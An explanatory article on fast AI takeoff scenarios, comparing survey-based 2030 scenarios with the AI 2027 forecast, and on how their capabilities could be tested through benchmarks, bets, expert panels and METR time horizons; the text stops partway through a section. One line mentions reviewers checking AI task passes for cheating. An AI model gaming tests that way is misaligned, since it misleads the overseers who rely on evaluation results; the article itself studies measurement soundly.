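# Which AI capabilities in fast-takeoff scenarios can be measured today, and which need new abilities

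## What do fast-takeoff scenarios say AI will be able to do?

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years. Forecasters disagree about how likely one is, and they often argue using scenarios, which are concrete accounts of what AI systems can do by a given date, such as finishing years of research in days, writing a prize-worthy novel or repairing the plumbing in a stranger's house. Two detailed sets of such capabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, and from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that automates its own research.

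The word "takeoff" involves both a level of capability and a speed of change. "AI writes software better than any human freelancer" describes a level, while "AI research advances ten times as fast as it would without AI" describes a speed. Very fast progress can still raise the level by only a limited amount, as an example in *AI 2027* shows. In the example, the amount of computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, has been halving every year. Automation then makes research 100 times faster, so the amount halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, automated researchers hit the same limits after 18 to 36 days, and progress levels off after five to ten halvings. AI could also reach a very high level at a steady, unremarkable pace.

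*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the story, measures takeoff as the time from an AI that can do all the coding in AI research to one with "wildly superhuman capabilities". A list of capabilities can therefore mark where a takeoff begins or ends, but describing its speed requires dates or a mechanism.

### Three pictures of the end of 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey that includes the institute's full list. Respondents imagined a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists voting at the end of 2030 on which of three scenarios best matches the world, and gave the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant; in the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator;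 and in the rapid one, it competes with the best human minds and workers and can surpass them.

Five indicators define the scenarios: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. The survey text covers them in roughly that order but doesn't label them, so the sorting below involves some judgement.

| Indicator | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student; breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run labs | Autonomous labs with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion components | Autonomous researchers shrink years of work to months, weeks or days, with results such as tailor-made cancer cures |
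| Problem-solving | About half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours; most customer complaints | Almost all freelance software jobs of up to 5 days; nearly all of a customer-service team's work | No human freelance software engineer does better, and no customer-service, paralegal or administrative worker |
| Creativity | Respectable short stories; a 3-minute song on a par with a major-label release | A 100,000-word novel that a mainstream publisher could release after ordinary editing | A novel of Pulitzer or Booker calibre, and an album fit for the top Grammy |
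| Agency | Well-defined errands of up to an hour; booking a week's family holiday | Operational projects of several days, with suppliers, budgets and mishaps | Negotiating book and film contracts; running the publisher and the studio as highly competent chief executives would |
| Robotics | Coffee and dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional human help | The same chores in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people; taxis that drive anywhere a human can | Chores and plumbing repairs in any home in the world; taxis 99.9% safer than human drivers |

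The measure of capability tends to change partway across a row. For software, the slow scenario has AI completing half of 8-hour jobs, and the moderate scenario has it completing almost all 5-day jobs. The rapid scenario compares AI with people instead, without specifying a job length or completion rate. The survey text leaves open whether a system would meet that standard if it could do every five-day job on the market but still lost to a good freelancer on a three-month project. For fiction, the length grows from a short story to a full novel, then stays the same while the required quality rises from "publishable" to "prize-winning", which is for judges to decide. The robotics scenarios differ mostly in the variety of settings, from some homes to any American home to any home anywhere.

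The level of human ability that AI must reach also varies within the rapid scenario. AI has to beat every freelance programmer, but the household robot, which washes dishes and mends leaks, need only be faster and more reliable than most people, and the AI executive need only match a highly competent human one. Karger and colleagues summarise the scenario as one in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. This is a fair summary, but the full text is more uneven, and many of the abilities it describes are at the top of the human range or a little above it, not far beyond it.

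These scenarios describe what AI *can* do. Karger and colleagues told respondents that a capability counts once some system has it at about the cost and reliability of a human professional, even if regulation, social norms or slow integration keep AI from being used for that work. So the rapid scenario could be true in 2030 even if law firms still employ as many paralegals as they do now. Counting the jobs lost or the companies using AI would not settle whether it had come true.

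Each scenario also combines several capabilities, so respondents had to pick the best overall match even if they expected AI to improve quickly at coding and slowly at kitchen tasks. When respondents departed from the scenario text in their written explanations, they most often assumed faster progress on cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, according to Karger and colleagues.

Most respondents thought the rapid scenario was the least likely of the three. Economists gave it 14.0% on average, compared with 47.4% for moderate and 38.6% for slow. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave it 12.6%, and the general public gave it 18.1%. Experts in the institute's larger, repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gave it 23% on average (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In February 2026, LEAP respondents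 still gave the scenario a higher probability than the economists' survey had found. All these figures predate the AI systems of the second half of 2026.

### A ladder on which each step speeds up the next

*AI 2027* has a shorter list, and its four milestones are nearly all about AI research itself. The table gives their dates in the story and two sets of median estimates from Kokotajlo and Lifland. The first is how long people working without AI help would need to get from each milestone to the next. The second is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software would improve with the system's help than without any AI.

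| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the story | Human-only time to the next milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, on the same terms | August 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
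| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | – | 2,000 |

The full definitions are stricter than the labels suggest. A system counts as a superhuman coder only if the company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The survey's phrase about freelance engineers sets no condition on the number of copies or their speed. An AI that was slightly better than every freelancer and cost the same would meet the survey's description but fall well short of the superhuman coder, the first milestone in *AI 2027*.

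That condition is there because the copies are meant to speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. In their scenario, a superhuman coder takes over most of the second task, while human scientists still choose the experiments. Research speeds up, but much less than coding does, because experiments still take time to run. Faster research leads sooner to the next system, which is also good at choosing experiments. After that, people no longer limit the pace of research, and each improved system is used to develop its successor.

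The forecast depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research. Going from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take people about four years without AI. A constant fivefold speed-up would cut that to roughly ten months, and a constant 25-fold speed-up to about two. Kokotajlo and Lifland simulated a speed-up that rises gradually from fivefold to 25-fold, with a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already has the researcher's skills, and got a median of 0.3 years. The median human-only estimates for all three steps add up to 118 years, which the forecast shortens to about one.

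In *AI 2027*, the dates from August 2027 onward depend on AI speeding up AI research. The capabilities in the survey's rapid scenario don't depend on one another in this way. The scenario doesn't suggest that an AI able to write a Booker-calibre novel would hasten the arrival of a robot plumber, and a reader could remove either one without affecting the rest. It does include research that shrinks from years to days, but its examples are energy-storage materials and cancer cures. It doesn't mention AI research, the one kind that would help produce the other capabilities on the list. The survey's scenario can therefore be checked by testing capabilities one at a time. *AI 2027* also claims that automation will accelerate AI research, which could be false even if every capability arrived, since companies might automate all their coding and find that research barely accelerated.

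Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from coder to researcher is a scientific problem that needs new methods, not just more engineering. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. They have since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

In a later version of the model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI capability to take less time than the one before. New ideas get harder to find as a field advances, which lengthens the doublings, but AI systems also get better at judging which experiments are worth running (the group calls this research taste), which shortens them. If the improvement in judgement has the larger effect, the model produces a takeoff of months. Otherwise,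 the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more computing power. After adjusting the model's output, Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, estimated a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance in under three.

The predicted dates have shifted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and in July Lifland and Kokotajlo revised that to about 75%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main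 reason was an outside estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and a new benchmark score alone might not have changed their forecasts.

### Rapid progress with growth of 3.5% a year

Even when they assumed the rapid scenario, most economists forecast growth far below an economic takeoff. Karger and colleagues asked them to forecast annual growth in inflation-adjusted US gross domestic product (GDP) for 2025–29 and 2045–49. With no scenario assumed, the median forecast was 2.5% for both periods. Assuming rapid progress, it was 3.3% for the first and 3.5% for the second. People who work in AI companies or AI policy forecast faster growth, at 5.3% for the second period. The US economy grew by an average of 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973, and writers on "explosive growth" have discussed rates of around 30%.

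The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, and the best written reasoning won prizes. The final sample held 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues checked the answers for consistency and invited respondents to revise any that conflicted. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts that the results will remain "the best set of estimates we have" for some time.

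The reason economists gave most often was that general-purpose technologies spread slowly and unevenly: electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also pointed to shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars. These arguments are about how an economy absorbs a capability, which is within economists' expertise. The economists disagreed with one another mostly about this too. Differences over how a given scenario would affect the economy accounted for 16.1% of the total variance in their growth forecasts for 2030, while differences over which scenario would arrive accounted for 0.3%. Most of the remainder was each forecaster's own uncertainty.

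Some of the weaknesses are common in surveys. Only 3% of the invited experts completed this one, and only two of the 69 economists were among those Karger and colleagues had classed as well known. Weighting the answers to resemble the invited population lowered the 2045–49 figure from 4.0% to 3.5%. The survey also showed historical growth rates prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have anchored on them.

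The choice of growth windows is a bigger problem for anyone interested in takeoff. The scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the first window closes at the beginning of 2030, before those capabilities need to exist. The second opens fifteen years later, so a boom in the 2030s would fall between the two. One economist in the sample similarly wrote that growth peaks while firms are adopting a technology and drops back once they have finished, so growth in 2045–49 could look ordinary even after a surge in 2040–45.

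The economists probably didn't expect a large boom before 2050, since it would show up in their forecasts for that year. Under rapid progress, they forecast a median household income of $100,000 in 2050, after inflation, about 7% more than the $93,175 they forecast with no scenario assumed. The typical household might miss out on a boom if the gains went to owners of capital, and the economists did expect the richest tenth to hold 80% of wealth by 2050, up from 71.2% in 2023. They also expected labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55%. Those are big changes, but the United States has seen both levels before.

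The forecasts spread widely around the medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for 2045–49 under rapid progress, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of growth above 8.43%. One economist entered 20% as the best case and −100%, representing catastrophe, as the worst.

A group of informed economists, asked to suppose that AI can do everything in the right-hand column of the first table, still forecast economic growth near the post-war pace. That is decent evidence that the rapid scenario would not necessarily cause an economic explosion. It is much weaker evidence about the kind of takeoff *AI 2027* describes, because Karger and colleagues did not ask how capable AI would become after 2030. An economist who expected AI to stop improving at the rapid level and one who expected superintelligence by 2032 could both have forecast 3.5% growth.

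## What turns a scenario phrase into a test?

The phrase "No human freelance software engineer can outperform AI" leaves open which jobs to set, which engineers to invite and what counts as winning. Two research teams could therefore run careful experiments on the same system and reach opposite verdicts. Turning the phrase into a test means settling those points before anyone sees a result.

### What a definition has to settle

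Testing any capability raises much the same points: the tasks, the people who serve as the comparison, the cost, the reliability, the amount of human help, and who judges. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions cover these points more fully than others. Alongside the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues asked about a household robot that can do at least four of five named chores. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that LEAP's panel used in April and May 2026.

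| Point to settle | Freelance software (rapid scenario) | Household robot | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Freelance jobs of no stated kind or length | Four of five named chores | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Comparison | Every human freelancer | The median human | A professional at the 90th percentile, as of 2025 |
| Cost | Computing for no more than a 2025 professional's pay | No limit, but the robot must be on sale | Up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
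| Reliability | At least a professional's | More than 99% of attempts | No separate figure |
| Human help | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Judge | A future panel, voting on the whole scenario | The median member of a future panel | More than half of LEAP's panelists |

The robot question is the closest to a ready-made test. It requires a single robot to handle the dishwasher, do the laundry from hamper to wardrobe, unload groceries, do basic cooking and vacuum. Testers would still have to choose the homes, but they can calculate the number of attempts from the reliability figure. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds more than 99% of the time, they would need 299 attempts at each chore without a failure, because a robot that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 299 in a row.

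A much looser question in the same survey is whether AI systems "generally implement human-requested tasks correctly, avoiding obvious harms" and need minimal oversight for most tasks. "Generally", "obvious", "minimal" and "most" could each be defined by a number, and forecasters who assume different numbers would be forecasting different things.

The rapid scenario's cost condition can be read in two ways. Karger and colleagues allow a computing cost no higher than the salary of a suitable professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". Suppose an AI finishes in ten minutes a job that takes an engineer 40 hours, and the engineer earns $60 an hour. If "the same amount of time" means the AI's ten minutes, the AI may use $10 of computing. If it means the engineer's 40 hours, the limit is $2,400. The second reading makes more economic sense, and many more systems would meet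 it. Both readings count only computing, not the wages of whoever checks the AI's work or, for a robot, the price of the machine.

None of the three definitions limits human help, which is easy to overlook. An engineer who splits a job into ten clear steps for the AI, then sends two back for correction, has done part of the job. A tester has to forbid such help or count the hours the engineer spends on it.

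The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" without a task list, as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This definition covers everything that a set of test problems leaves out, such as vague instructions and old code that nobody understands, because the company would be weighing its engineers' whole contribution. But companies don't face that choice, so outsiders have to infer what they would choose. The group's original model inferred it from the length of coding task that AI can complete.

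### Beating each rival and beating all of them

Suppose an AI beats any given freelancer on 90% of jobs, and 20 freelancers attempt the same job. If the 20 results are independent, the AI beats all of them with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To have a 90% chance of beating all 20, it would need to beat each one 99.5% of the time. With the original 90% rate and 100 freelancers, it would come first about once in 38,000 jobs.

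Real results would not be independent, because all 20 freelancers are compared with the same piece of AI work. If the AI misunderstands the client, it probably loses to most of them. If it beats everyone on 80% of jobs and has an even chance against each freelancer on the other 20%, it still beats each of them 90% of the time, but now it comes first on 80% of jobs. In the extreme case, where it beats either everybody or nobody on each job, it comes first on 90%.

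Specialisation has the opposite effect. Suppose that on every job, two of the 20 freelancers are specialists who do it better than the AI, and that each freelancer specialises in a tenth of the jobs. The AI again beats each freelancer on 90% of the jobs, but it never comes first.

So an AI that wins 90% of its comparisons with individual freelancers could be the best choice for anywhere from none of the jobs to nine in ten. If it is the best choice for none, it may still have a record over a hundred jobs that no single freelancer beats, but a client who always knew the right specialist would never hire it. Whether that AI meets the scenario's standard depends on how one reads the phrase. A test has to specify whether the AI is compared with each person over many jobs or with the best person for each job, which is a far harder standard to meet.

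The AGI definition avoids some of this by specifying a percentile of workers and a share of tasks. But it still requires AI to reach that level in "every" occupation, so AI that falls short in just one would not meet the definition.

### When a score does not match its label

Even a fully defined test can fail to measure the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term construct validity for how well a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. GSM8K, for example, is a well-known benchmark of "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Its tasks are school word problems, and a model scores by giving exactly the right final answer. Using that score to support a claim about mathematical reasoning in general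 requires a further argument, which can be weak.

Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most benchmarks defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 53.4% offered any evidence of validity. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers usually can't tell whether a gap between two models is more than chance. These percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The review stops at 2024, before benchmarks in which AI agents work for hours became widespread.

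Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same ability. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. The rankings from one widely reported test of social bias were closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias tests.

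Rising scores on a reasoning benchmark, a knowledge benchmark and a comprehension benchmark may therefore reflect a single improvement. Part of the overlap could come from the choice of models. The open ones ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and a very large model tends to beat a very small one at everything. Still, the finding is a reason not to count each rising score as separate evidence that a broad scenario is arriving.

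A benchmark also stops measuring progress once it is saturated, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum. Systems can pass a threshold long before the benchmark is saturated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. Anyone who had chosen 33% as a marker of 2030-level ability would have had to decide whether progress had been very fast or the marker had been too low.

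Leaked questions also inflate scores, because a model that trained on the questions and answers can recall an answer without working it out. The risk is greater when benchmark designers reuse material, and 42.6% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review drew on earlier ones. LiveCodeBench Pro reduces this risk by adding new problems over time, but a later set may be harder and lead to lower scores.

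Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score, and this is the bias that matters most for the rapid scenario. In the same review, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one, and only 13.0% used human ratings. For practical reasons, Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that required human evaluation or more than one exchange. Negotiating a film contract has no stored answer and takes many exchanges. Selection can mislead even within mathematics. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that suit mental arithmetic, so a good score on it doesn't predict how a model will handle large numbers.

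Forecasters can predict benchmark scores accurately and still disagree about what is coming. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for five benchmarks related to AI research. Two people who both made that forecast could still disagree about whether the benchmarks are a good proxy for AI research.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

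People who bet on a prediction have to write their definitions down. On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Under the terms they published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

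At those odds, Brundage needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site gave him a 17% chance of winning.

The two men covered most of the points in a good definition. They suggested a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task as a rough limit. They allowed some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. They excluded physical tasks and left the decision to a panel of judges acceptable to both. They also told the judges not to fail a task merely because nobody had tried it, so the panel may have to rule on what a system could have done.

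The tasks themselves range from nearly mechanical to almost entirely a matter of opinion.

| Task | What a tester can check | What needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify | Success on 20 papers out of 20 | Which papers to use |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Play, and solutions to original puzzles | Which games represent "almost any" |
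| Watch a new film and follow it | Answers about characters, motives and twists | Whether the AI knows when to laugh |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about it | Answers about plot and conflicts | Readings that go beyond the literal text |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request | Length, and any bugs that tests expose | Whether bugs remain, and whether the program is what the user wanted |
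| Write short biographies and obituaries | Facts, against reliable sources | "Engaging", and up to *New York Times* quality |
| Write legal briefs | Whether the cited cases exist | "Cogent, persuasive" |
| Write books, fiction and non-fiction | How much people helped | "Pulitzer-caliber" |
| Write screenplays | How much people helped | "Oscar-caliber" |
| Make scientific discoveries | How much people helped | "Paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" |

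The proof task was vague at first because it covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected, a footnote narrowed it to papers that rest on results already in computer-readable libraries, or within a limited number of pages of them, and set the pass mark at 20 out of 20. The revised test is clear but severe, since an AI that succeeded on 95% of such papers would get all 20 only 36% of the time if its failures were independent.

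The film, novel and game tasks could also easily become fair tests. Requiring new works and forbidding the use of reviews guards against leaked answers. Briefs and obituaries can be only partly checked by lookup, since a clerk can confirm that a case exists but a reader has to judge whether the writing is persuasive. The only standard for the last three tasks is a prize, which reflects a particular committee's choices in particular years.

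Brundage can't win unless an AI passes at least one of those three tasks, because the other seven would leave him one short. The judges would have to accept a book, screenplay or discovery as prize-calibre, so the outcome depends on the least defined words on the list, however carefully the other tasks are drafted.

### Leaving the verdict to a future panel

Marcus and Brundage's judges are a common solution to this problem. If nobody can define "Pulitzer-caliber" now, a forecaster can predict what a group of informed people will conclude later. The question then has a definite answer on a set date, so researchers can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, likewise used a hypothetical expert panel as the standard in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), its pilot survey of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters.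 METR had carefully defined a threefold acceleration of AI progress, but some participants still seemed to interpret the phrase differently.

The drawback is that forecasters must predict both the state of AI and the opinion of the panel. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to allow for both. LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, shows how easily the two get confused.

Respondents to that survey predicted what percentage of LEAP's own panelists would pick each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), the blogger titotal objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

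Elections show the difference between a forecast vote share and a chance of winning. As *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) explains, a candidate with a forecast vote share of 52% and a standard error of 2 points has about an 84% chance of winning. With a standard error of 4 points, the same 52% would mean a 69% chance. Barnfield and colleagues (2025, *Public Opinion Quarterly*) note that converting one number to the other with any precision requires the variance of the vote-share estimate, and LEAP's question did not collect it.

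In LEAP's case, one expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and most of the rest "moderate". Another might think there is a 23% chance of a takeoff so obvious that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. LEAP scored answers by squared error, which rewards giving the share you expect on average, so both experts should answer 23%, even though the first gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote.

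Doubts about the panel's judgement distort the answer further. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel will declare it with 90% probability if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%, well above the 23% chance the expert gives to rapid progress itself.

In the institute's corrected report, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking about a future vote because the answer can be scored, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that even someone stubborn enough to call any outcome "rapid" can usefully predict what his peers will think. He also said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, because each rested on several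 pieces of evidence.

The defence justifies asking about the panel, but the answers still don't show what the experts themselves believed. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and if the report's own writers confused the versions, other respondents probably did too. titotal suggests asking each expert separately for their own probability, the probability that the panel will choose each scenario, and the share of panelists who would agree if the expert turned out to be right. This would take respondents longer, but it would separate their views about AI from their views about the panel.

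Karger and colleagues' later survey did ask for a probability, so the economists' 14.0% for the rapid scenario can't be compared with LEAP's original 23%. When LEAP's panelists answered the newer question in February 2026, the median expert gave the rapid scenario 20%, against 10% in the main survey. But the new instructions quoted LEAP's earlier averages, including 22.3% of panelists for "rapid", so respondents saw a vote share they could anchor on just before estimating a probability.

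Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also raises a problem that no change to the voting rule would fix. The slowest scenario already includes robots that load dishwashers in some homes, so respondents who doubt even that have no slower scenario to choose. A vote for "slow" as the best match might mean that the scenario came true or that almost nothing happened.

### Three grades of measurability

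The capabilities in the scenarios fall into three grades, according to the best test that anyone could run today.

A capability is *directly measurable* if testers can set the task itself, under the stated conditions, and learn the result soon afterwards. Loading a dishwasher and turning a proof into a form that a computer can verify are both examples. A capability is *measurable by proxy* if testers can only set something smaller, tidier or easier to score, and then have to argue that success would carry over to the full task. Outperforming every freelance programmer is an example. A capability is *observable only after the fact* if the evidence appears only in its later effects on the world. A cancer cure has to work in patients, and a discovery has to change what other scientists do before it counts as paradigm-shifting.

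The grade applies to the whole phrase, including words such as "any" and "every". Testers can measure directly whether a robot succeeds in 99% of homes, given a random sample of homes and enough attempts. They can't do the same for "no human freelancer", because a freelancer outside the sample might be better. A vote in 2030 doesn't change a capability's grade, because the panelists will have the same benchmarks, proxies and after-the-fact evidence as everyone else.

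## Can AI outperform every human programmer?

Software is the easiest part of the rapid scenario to test, because a computer can check much of the work by running it. AI now does very well on predefined programming tasks and in contests, but its results are much more mixed when the code has to go into a product. Most of the disagreement about how good AI programmers are stems from that gap.

### How METR measures a time horizon

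To calculate an AI system's time horizon, METR rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. If a system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR first pays engineers with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody has tried or completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. AI systems then attempt each task several times, generally with the same instructions. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.

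Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, which it sets out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the *h* and *β* that best match each system's passes and failures. The equation is easier to read as odds:

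$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

If a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, about the highest that METR has reported for a public model, and *β* is 0.6, then making a task ten times shorter multiplies the odds of success by 10^0.6, or about 4. The 80% horizon is therefore 2.7 hours. This slope is only illustrative, but it is close to what METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. With a steeper slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 6.75 hours. Extending the shallower curve to 99% gives a horizon of 46 seconds. That figure should not be taken literally, but it shows how little can be inferred about reliability from a 50% horizon alone.

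*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simpler model, in which an AI runs the same risk of failure in each minute of a task. Under that model, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, or 8.7 hours in this example. METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 puts the 80% horizon at only about a tenth of the 50% horizon. So Opus 4.6, at least, failed short tasks more often than a constant risk would predict.

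A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks can be very different. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A client who could tell in advance which jobs the system would complete would get much more out of it than you would expect from the 50% average.

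### From under two hours to 27

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated that growth had been faster in recent years, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

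The newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

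That comparison is more relevant to the scenario than the time horizon is. The horizon calculation uses human results only to estimate how long tasks take, and it leaves out human failures because METR averages only the successful times. An AI that succeeds on half of all 27-hour tasks could be worse than most engineers, if they nearly always finish such tasks, or better than most, if they usually give up. To tell whether AI outperforms people, a tester needs success rates for both, or scores for both on the same task.

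Growth in time horizons has held up better than some forecasters expected. Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Growth is still tenfold a year, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

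In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one surprising model was a poor reason to abandon the trend.

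METR also set tasks that a program cannot mark, and the models did less well on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. Freelance programmers need similar judgement to work out what a client needs and whether a design is worth building.

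### Why the horizon is getting harder to pin down

In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on only five of them. The other lengths were estimates. METR later warned that this set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

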